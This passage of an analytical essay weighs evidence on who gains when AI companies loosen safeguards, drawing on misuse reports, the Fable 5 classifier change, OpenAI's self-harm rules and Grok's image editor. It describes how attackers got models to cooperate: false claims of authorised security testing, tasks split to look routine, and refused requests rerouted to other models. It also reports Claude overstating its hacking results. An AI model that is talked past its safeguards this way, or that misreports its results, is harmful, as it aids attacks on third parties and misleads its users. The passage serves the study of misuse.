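All the trials with human participants tested models from 2025, and researchers struggle to keep up with new releases. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that pace, models in December 2026 could reliably complete hacking tasks about ten times as long as in August 2025.

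Companies have also strengthened their safeguards since then, including the wide safety margin around Fable 5. Novices could now gain more from loosening, because the restrictions block more requests and the answers they withhold are more likely to be right. The ceiling of about 1.4 from mid-2025 may therefore be too low for a company that loosens its rules today.

The worked example assumed that an answer to a low-skill adversary does one unit of harm and an answer to a sophisticated one does 100. A gap that wide is still plausible for laboratory biology, because novices so often fail at the bench. It is harder to defend for hacking, where an AI agent can make up for much of what the user doesn't know. If each answer to a low-skill adversary did ten units of harm, dropping the block would add 63,000 units from that group, more than six times the 10,000 from the sophisticated group.

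## What do misuse reports show about who exploits AI models?

Trials with volunteers show what an unskilled person could do with a model, but not who tries to do harm with one. The main public evidence on that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. The reports describe spies, extortionists and scammers. They mostly cover requests that a model answered despite its restrictions, whereas loosening those restrictions affects the requests it still refuses.

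### 832 banned accounts

The largest set of cases is Anthropic's. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. They logged 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, from scouting a target to stealing its data.

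They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm they asked for, and the damage they did or could have done. Guru and colleagues added these factors rather than multiplying them, as traditional risk formulas do, because multiplying would give a zero to someone who had built working malware with Claude but hadn't yet attacked anyone. They wanted to keep such cases visible. The score therefore measures how worrying an account looks, not how likely its attacks are to succeed.

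The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more low- and mid-skill users asking Claude for help during live break-ins instead of only while preparing for them.

Preparation was still the main use. In 69% of the accounts, Claude helped develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk. The scoring method probably explains some of that link, because it gives this kind of activity some of the highest weights.

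### Did experts get the most?

Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and found that skill only weakly predicted the rest of it (r = 0.28). Differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the remaining score (r² ≈ 0.08). If experts were the main beneficiaries, the most skilled users should have had the highest scores, and the correlation should have been stronger.

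The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor predictor (r = 0.27). The median account used 16, which Guru and colleagues say might have pointed to a well-funded, experienced group five years ago. It also made no difference whether people used a chat window or Claude Code.

Plenty of people with modest skills got Claude to do serious work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that experts get most of the benefit because only they know what to ask for and how to get it. But the correlation is still positive, so the study doesn't show that unskilled people gained the most either.

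The way Anthropic finds accounts could also have weakened the correlation. Suppose it tends to notice people who are either highly skilled, perhaps because an intelligence partner is already tracking them, or doing something obviously damaging. Unskilled people who achieved little would then be missing from the data. The remaining unskilled people would be unusually successful, so skill would seem to matter less than it does.

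The scores are also capped at 100 and average 46.8, so the most dangerous account can score only about twice the average. The worked example assumed that answering a sophisticated adversary does 100 times as much harm as answering a low-skill one. These 832 accounts could differ that much in the harm they do without the difference showing in their scores.

### A state group posing as security testers

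Guru and colleagues name only one account holder that scored the full 100, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

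Claude Code did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a system, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. It built the software that connected those tools to Claude and carried the results of one step into the next. The number of techniques it used was similar to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts.

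The operators got Claude to cooperate by saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. These tactics worked until the persistent activity set off Anthropic's detection systems.

In the study of student cyber-defenders, models seemed to refuse users more often when the users said they were authorised. The GTG-1002 case shows that the same kind of claim can work for an attacker, at least as part of a carefully built set of prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the group's attempts failed, so we can't tell from this case how often the claim works.

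Attackers without state backing can use this cover story too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month. This person gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which claimed that they were testing networks under official support contracts. In the worked example, a stated-purpose rule let through 95% of requests from sophisticated adversaries and only 10% of those from low-skill ones. If anyone can copy a convincing cover story into a settings file, the two figures should be much closer together.

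Skill still helped GTG-1002 in one respect. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its output. A novice would have had more trouble doing that.

### Spies and thieves in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of its hacking cases are worth comparing.

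GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators were particularly interested in military drones and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic. They had their own malware and clearly knew how to use it.

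AI mainly made the spies faster. Spies have usually had to replace their tools whenever defenders learned to recognise them, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. A new detection rule might therefore delay the group only briefly.

The other case involves criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, and in roughly 34 hours they also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. The operators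 often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave Claude a stolen password and a general goal, and Claude worked out the steps.

They also stole API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself to an AI company. One criminal used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. The victim pays for that use, and the activity appears to come from the victim. Stolen keys are therefore also a problem for any scheme that gives verified customers looser safeguards.

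The attackers in Anthropic's cases don't look like the novices in the trials, so the cases support a slightly narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. ShinyHunters had already carried out large thefts. A group that used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock included two Chinese undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. A lone activist who got into at least 14 organisations connected with European politics had built a custom scanner to find exposed API keys.

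These attackers seem to have lacked staff. They could probably have written most of the scripts themselves, given time, but they couldn't have run dozens of break-ins at once. The division into low-skill and sophisticated adversaries leaves out this group, which may be among those who benefit most from AI models that do the work themselves. Its members would have a middling *a* in the formula, since they could have gotten any single answer without the model, but not thousands of them.

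### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

The September report also includes five biology cases, all involving working scientists. In two, the scientists planned research on making viruses more dangerous or better adapted to mammals. In another, they wrote a grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. In the other two, they designed or redesigned toxins with AI's help. The scientists or their suppliers got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries, and several of the projects had state support.

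Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The same research could lead to a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon, and the company points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet bioweapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Because scientists may not know what their work is for, even an AI company with full access to the logs can't reliably divide the people making this kind of request into honest users and adversaries, as the formula requires.

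Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application for the first virus project but largely allowed the toxin work, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from developing new compounds. The classifier also allowed the immune-evasion application, since it described weakening a virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted that whole application in about an hour.

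These cases support Anthropic's argument that capable people can present sensitive work as ordinary research. They are weaker evidence that loosening restrictions mainly helps such people. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and even there, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

### What people did after a refusal

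The most useful cases for judging looser rules are those in which safeguards hindered the user's requests, because looser rules might let those requests through.

The blocked virus project came through an online platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer responded by having a competitor's model handle the requests that Claude refused. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described to it as a fix for over-refusal. In the other virus case, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mostly clerical help.

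Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It started with Fable 5, but its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

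Other people tried to get around restrictions by changing their requests. A cell in Yemen that was developing guided rockets hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. In a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants in a text meant to make the security forces target them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

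So refusals hindered capable adversaries, not only honest users, but they didn't end any of these projects. Zhipu and the two virus researchers all found another model, though at least one of them got a much weaker one. Each would probably have gained from looser restrictions, depending on how much better the model they wanted was than the one they got. That gain could be large for the researcher left with Haiku 4.5 and small for Zhipu, which had another leading model to use. People who gave up after one refusal are unlikely to appear in a threat report, so these cases may understate how effective refusals are.

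Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models apart from one distillation case. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company credits its safeguards, and Zhipu's retreat suggests that they did deter people. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period, and the Mythos models were available only to selected partners. Some attempts to misuse Fable 5 may also have become misuse of Opus, because flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8.

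### New abilities or faster work?

OpenAI's and Google's reports help show whether Anthropic's cases are unusual. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities, according to Anvilogic's *OpenAI Tracks Phish, Malware Tooling, And Low-Reach Influence Campaigns*. The models refused openly malicious prompts, and most abuse attempts fell into a "gray zone" that included translation and dual-use code. Companies are also most likely to loosen their rules for these gray-zone requests.

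OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives examples of people moving between models. The operators of one set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, then asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI also learned from Anthropic that the same people were behind a propaganda operation OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and one Anthropic had removed from Claude.

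OpenAI's more recent reports deal largely with fraud and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated police. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. The Russian one set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT helped with tasks such as faking leaked documents, which propagandists could do long before chatbots.

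Google's reports on hacking describe increasingly advanced uses of AI over the course of 2026. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' productivity gains in scouting targets, tricking people and writing malware. In May, Google announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. By November, Google described attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that act on their own.

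The zero-day is the best evidence of a new ability in any of these reports, since finding such flaws used to take rare expertise. Anthropic reports a comparable case, in which the group with the Chinese undergraduates used an automated search to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Still, Anthropic says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers stole passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited systems that their owners hadn't updated. According to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google's findings in September still pointed to efficiency as the attackers' main advantage.

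AI that only speeds up existing kinds of attack can still change who is able to carry them out. An intelligence agency that automates its phishing saves on salaries, but the same automation can let one person with no team attack forty companies instead of one. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, draws the same lesson from Google's September report. Loosening restrictions in ways that only make routine work quicker could therefore help small crews more than states.

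National CIO Review also reports that prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Criminals would have less reason to pay more for access to closed models if freely available open-weight models served them just as well. Anthropic says one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of getting into an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But the higher prices may partly reflect computing costs, because running a large open-weight model is expensive and somebody else pays for the computing power a stolen account uses.

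### Who is missing from the reports

A company can only report the misuse it finds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers, and OpenAI's Cambodian case began with one from WhatsApp. The reports omit anyone who evades all of these sources, and sophisticated adversaries are presumably better at evading them.

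Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The 832 accounts are a broader selection, but people who did very little would have left too little detail to be included.

Sophisticated adversaries can be underrepresented in a company's list of bans because they are harder to catch, yet overrepresented in its misuse reports because it selects the most interesting cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 low-skill adversaries and 100 sophisticated ones misuse a model, and the company catches and bans 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. Sophisticated adversaries are then 9% of the people misusing the model but about 2% of those banned. If the company writes up the 20 most interesting cases and 10 of them involve sophisticated adversaries, that group makes up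 50% of the report.

Each company also sees only the activity on its own service. GTG-1002 may have used other models, and Anthropic would not necessarily know. An adversary who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with any AI company. One China-based user who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also connected that software to a model running on an internal network.

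The reports also omit how many accounts asked similar questions for good reasons, so 832 banned accounts could be a large or a tiny share of the accounts that ask Claude about hacking. Anthropic's review of 35 research efforts is a rare exception, though it covers only institutions already under suspicion.

The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic's cases support its policy of strict safeguards and verified access, and many of its distillation cases concern competitors. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November findings alongside a security product it sells. These interests may affect which cases the companies choose to report, though they don't make the cases false.

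### Why no report measures a loosening

None of these reports compares misuse before and after a company relaxed a rule. The 832-account study by Guru and colleagues comes closest, but it compares two halves of a year split by date, not by a change in restrictions. Anthropic was also improving its detection during that year, notably after GTG-1002. The study's data end in March 2026, before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August and let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in September. Four of the five biology cases in the September report date from May, before the classifier change.

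Comparing the number of banned accounts before and after a change could also mislead, because blocked requests help companies find misuse. Anthropic began investigating the virology platform because its classifier had blocked a request. If a company relaxes a classifier, it could detect fewer cases while actual misuse rises. The count could also fall because the new rules permit something the old ones didn't.

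To measure who gained, a company could keep running the old classifier without letting it block anything, and record every request that it would have stopped but the new one allows. The company could publish the total, then have reviewers sort a random sample of these requests by type of user. The sample would have to be large, because if one newly allowed request in 1,000 comes from a sophisticated adversary, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers would also need to look at whole accounts, since GTG-1002's individual requests seemed harmless.

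The company would also need a comparison group, which it could get by loosening the rule for a random half of its accounts first. Suppose it found 20 malicious accounts per million before the change and, three months later, 35 per million in the half with the looser rule and 30 per million in the other half. The rate rose by 15 per million in the first half, but it also rose by 10 in the half where the rule stayed the same, so the change accounts for only 5. The company would have to search both halves in the same way for this comparison to work.

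The company would then have to check which of the new answers other models could already give, and follow the accounts for months. It could publish the results as totals, without revealing how its classifier works or naming anyone. Anthropic already runs classifiers on its traffic, investigates accounts and compares its models' answers with those of weaker ones, so it has most of what it would need.

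## What happened when restrictions were loosened for everyone?

No company has published a comparison like that. The next best evidence is what happened after companies changed their rules or products for all users at once, and three such changes are documented well enough to examine. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. OpenAI rewrote its guidance on conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image editor to its chatbot Grok at the end of 2025.

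### What a changelog can show

OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and keeps the old ones online, so anyone can compare them. Comparing them is sometimes the only way to find a change, because OpenAI no longer promises a blog post for every update.

Usage policies are harder to trace because a company can replace the page. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that a law clinic at Sciences Po started and volunteers took over, partly solves this problem. It tracks 141 sets of terms from 48 AI services, with checks twice a day from September 2023. The collection lists December 1, 2025 as its end date, so it misses both the Grok episode and the Fable 5 update. System cards, the test reports that companies publish with a new model, describe the model at launch, so they don't cover later changes such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifier two months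 after release.

Even a complete set of a company's documents would show only what rules it wrote, not when its chatbot began to follow them. When OpenAI released the first *Model Spec* (2024), it said it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts of it drew on guidance from earlier training. Nine months later, in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the models people were using "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

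Behaviour can also change while the rules stay the same. A company can retrain a classifier without changing its usage policy, or add a tool that makes an existing prohibition much easier to break.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By its account, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On August 7 Anthropic announced a new version which, in its own testing, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. (It had tightened the same model's cybersecurity classifier only weeks earlier.)

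To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research.

Patients can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, students can use it to learn biology, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic admits that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

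The benefit was probably smaller than the 85% figure suggests. A user whose request fell back still got an answer from Opus 5, a capable model. Someone asking what a high cholesterol reading means loses little by the switch, so *a* was already high for many of the requests that Anthropic opened. Clinicians with complicated cases may have gained more. Research biologists have the most to gain, since Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks, but Anthropic still reroutes much of what they ask.

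Anthropic did not report how often the new classifier lets harmful requests through, and the drop in fallbacks doesn't measure this. In a hypothetical example, the old classifier reroutes 100,000 requests, 20 of them from people planning harm, and the new one lets 85,000 of the 100,000 through. Fallbacks would drop by 85% whether those 85,000 included all 20 or none of them.

Anthropic describes two changes behind the reduction. Its diagram of the update shows the boundary for blocking moving closer to the dangerous material, and the company says the classifier has become better at subtle distinctions. Moving the boundary would also let more harmful requests through, but better distinctions would not necessarily do so. An outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests each version blocks to tell how much each change contributed.

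Attackers may adapt as well. If the rules allow clinical and classroom questions, an attacker can disguise a harmful request as one of these. This would gain them little if the classifier still catches virology and toxicology however the request is framed, but Anthropic has published no test of that. Its September report lists no biological misuse of Fable 5, though it covers only about three weeks after the update, and a serious project could take months.

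### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

OpenAI's changes affected people who may be a danger to themselves. Its guidance in 2022 was to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, and later versions told the model to keep talking:

| Date | On the conversation | On self-harm itself |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | The same refusal |
| May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation" | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
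| February 2025 | "should never change or quit the conversation" | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

Under OpenAI's written rules in 2022, ChatGPT would have refused to talk with a user about their suicidal thoughts (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, Time). From May 2024, the Model Spec allowed ChatGPT to have that conversation but still required it to refuse requests for ways to die. The February 2025 version includes a sample reply to such a request, in which the model declines, offers sympathy and gives a crisis line. It also includes a reply that OpenAI counts as a violation, in which the model says it isn't comfortable with the topic and changes the subject.

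Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on purpose.

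The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI intentionally decided to "prioritize engagement". He also argued that OpenAI's instructions were contradictory because they required the model to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the complaint from the family's side, adds that in February 2025 OpenAI left suicide prevention out of its disallowed content and replaced the prohibition with an instruction to take care in risky situations.

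The dated texts support only part of this. OpenAI did move the rule from the general rules, where it was in May 2024, to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations" by February 2025, separate from a new list of disallowed content. But OpenAI kept the rule's wording and gave it "Platform" authority, which no user or developer can override. The instruction to stay in the conversation has only "User" authority, so the prohibition takes precedence if the two conflict.

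The move may even have closed a gap in the self-harm rule. The May 2024 version had an exception for translating or summarising material the user supplied, which overrode the rules listed before it, including the one on self-harm. In the February 2025 version, the exception applies only to rules on "restricted or sensitive content", and the self-harm rule does not seem to be in that category.

Still, a written ranking doesn't guarantee that a trained model follows it, so Edelson's argument could still be right. A model could learn to stay warm and engaged more reliably than it learns where to stop. According to *News Alert*, OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the original lawsuit that its safeguards can "degrade" over long exchanges. Raine was using GPT-4o, which came out before OpenAI changed its training method with GPT-5. If that model's safeguards degraded in this way, stricter wording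 in the Model Spec might not have protected him.

According to figures his family released, he went from a few dozen ChatGPT chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm language, to 200 a day in March (11%) and 300 a day in April (17%). That is about one such chat a day at most in January, 22 in March and 51 in April. The increase came after the February change, but a worsening crisis could produce the same pattern whatever the rules were, and one person's history has no comparison group. February 12 is the day OpenAI published the text, and ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed earlier, later or not at all.

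OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. Both statements could be true even if the conversations made things worse. The family counted about 100 chats with self-harm language every two days in April.

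The case is still at an early stage. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar lawsuits in January 2026, according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years. The court did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs until August.

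Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A court could rule on that charge without determining what effects the Model Spec changes had.

The worked example left out people in Raine's position, who aren't adversaries but may be hurt by the answers they get. They don't need a jailbreak or a cover story. They may return dozens of times a day, so harm can build up across replies that would each look acceptable to a reviewer. A company that checked only whether criminals were sending the newly allowed requests would miss this harm.

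Going back to refusals could hurt the same people. Someone who has told nobody else may feel rejected by the reply "I can't answer that" and stop looking for help. A bare refusal also leaves out the crisis line numbers that a fuller reply would include. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives, according to *News Alert*. Ostrovsky reports that Altman described such deaths as ChatGPT failing to save people.

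If the estimate is even roughly right, the choice of rule matters a great deal, but the estimate doesn't show which rule saves more lives. The lawsuits are a poor guide too, because they come from people who say the conversations did harm, and people who were helped have no reason to sue.

OpenAI has since tightened its approach for under-18s. In December 2025 it added principles for them to the Model Spec, and it applies safeguards that steer the model to take extra care when it discusses self-harm and suicide with them. These protections work only if OpenAI knows a user's age. It described applying them to people who say at sign-up that they are under 18, and through parental controls, so a teenager who gives a false age might not get them.

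### Grok's image editor

On December 29, 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, got a tool for altering photos with Grok. This was more a new feature with weak limits than a relaxed rule. TechSpot reports that X already prohibited illegal images, and that a spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make them would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded them. xAI had deliberately allowed adult material in August, when it introduced a "Spicy Mode". After the December release, anyone on X could ask Grok in a few words to change a picture of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly.

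Use of Grok rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared an image it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised and 101 (0.5%) to be sexualised images of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images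 in 11 days, including about 23,000 of likely children.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, since chance would usually shift it by no more than about 30,000 in either direction in a random sample of this size. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume that CCDH classified every image correctly. A CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, but it isn't clear how much of the AI's work people checked.

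CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. It counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as more explicit ones, so Musk's own bikini picture would presumably count. It didn't look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it couldn't separate altered photos of real people from images Grok created from scratch. It also didn't estimate how many images lacked the subject's consent. The estimate of three million therefore includes an unknown number of images that weren't abusive.

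Two other counts suggest that CCDH's estimate is about right. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The AI Forensics sample starts on December 25, four days before the editor's launch, so the new tool may not account for all of these images.

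Misusing Grok took no skill, since users could make sexualized images with simple text prompts, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). They didn't need a jailbreak, special software or, at first, a paid account. "Nudifying" apps already offered another way to make such images, and Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at the peak of its popularity in 2023.

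The surge suggests that *a* was lower, and that abusers gained more from Grok, than those alternatives alone would imply. Most of these people had probably never sought out a specialist site, so they didn't already have the images. For casual misuse, *a* should count only the alternatives that people would use. Also, *n* is fixed in the formula, but people would never have made many of the January requests without the editor and Musk's posts.

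On about January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood. It also promised to block users from creating such images in places where they are illegal. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated its measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by January 13–14.

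This is the only before-and-after measurement of outputs in the three cases, and it comes from a tightening of restrictions. Some of the fall may have come from fading interest or the switch to paying users, but it was so steep that the limits probably caused most of it. If so, xAI could have prevented much of the abuse by imposing those limits from the start.

The limits didn't cover everything. On X, Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its app and website stayed open, and AI Forensics found they could produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Some users may have moved there, where outsiders can't count the images they make privately. In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*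 (2026). Reuters found Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said the people shown hadn't consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, and the European Commission are still investigating whether X broke the law. Ofcom opened its investigation on January 12 and narrowed it in October to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". It also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That looks more like neglect than a considered decision to loosen restrictions.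 Since December 2 the EU has banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Why the outcomes differed

The changes allowed very different kinds of request. Anthropic allowed everyday biology questions but kept blocking the most dangerous subjects. Even if a harmful question got through, a novice with a good answer would still have to do the laboratory work, and most novices in the trials failed at that. With Grok, publishing the image was enough to cause the harm, so a lack of skill stopped nobody. With OpenAI's change, the harm depends on the user's state of mind and on how a conversation develops over weeks, neither of which has much to do with skill.

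The mix of users differed too. The worked example assumed that honest people send 99% of the blocked requests. That is plausible for questions about lab results, but a company can't assume it for a tool that attracts abuse by making it easy to undress strangers. If even a quarter of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample lacked consent, they would make up about 16% of everything Grok posted.

The Grok episode may also look worse than the others partly because Grok posted its images in public, where outside researchers were counting them within days. Conversations with Fable 5 and ChatGPT are private, so only Anthropic and OpenAI could do a similar count.

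## Does a careful partial answer change who gains?

The changes described so far mostly affected whether a user got an answer. OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, also affect how much of an answer the user gets. Partial answers replace some refusals and some full answers, so whether wrongdoers gain or lose depends on how often they previously got full answers.

### Two ways to ask about fireworks

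The fireworks question is one of a pair that OpenAI gave to o3, a reasoning model with the older training. Both prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, giving figures and a parts list. It refused the other, which opens with "Tell me how to light", reasoning that the instructions could help someone use an explosive or incendiary device, although that was equally true of the engineering version.

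OpenAI labels the plainer prompt malicious, although it doesn't mention hurting anyone and a hobbyist could easily have written it. Someone with technical training who meant harm would be more likely to write the engineering version, or could switch to it after one refusal. Judging intent from wording favours people who phrase their requests like specialists, whatever they plan to do. This may also be why the student cyber-defenders met more refusals when they used words like "exploit".

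GPT-5 replied to the engineering version by pointing the user to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems, and by offering a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. A licensed technician who has the data sheets can fill in the template and loses little, but a curious student or an attacker without them loses more. OpenAI doesn't show GPT-5's reply to the plainer prompt, so readers can't confirm from this example that GPT-5 treats the two prompts alike.

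### How the training works

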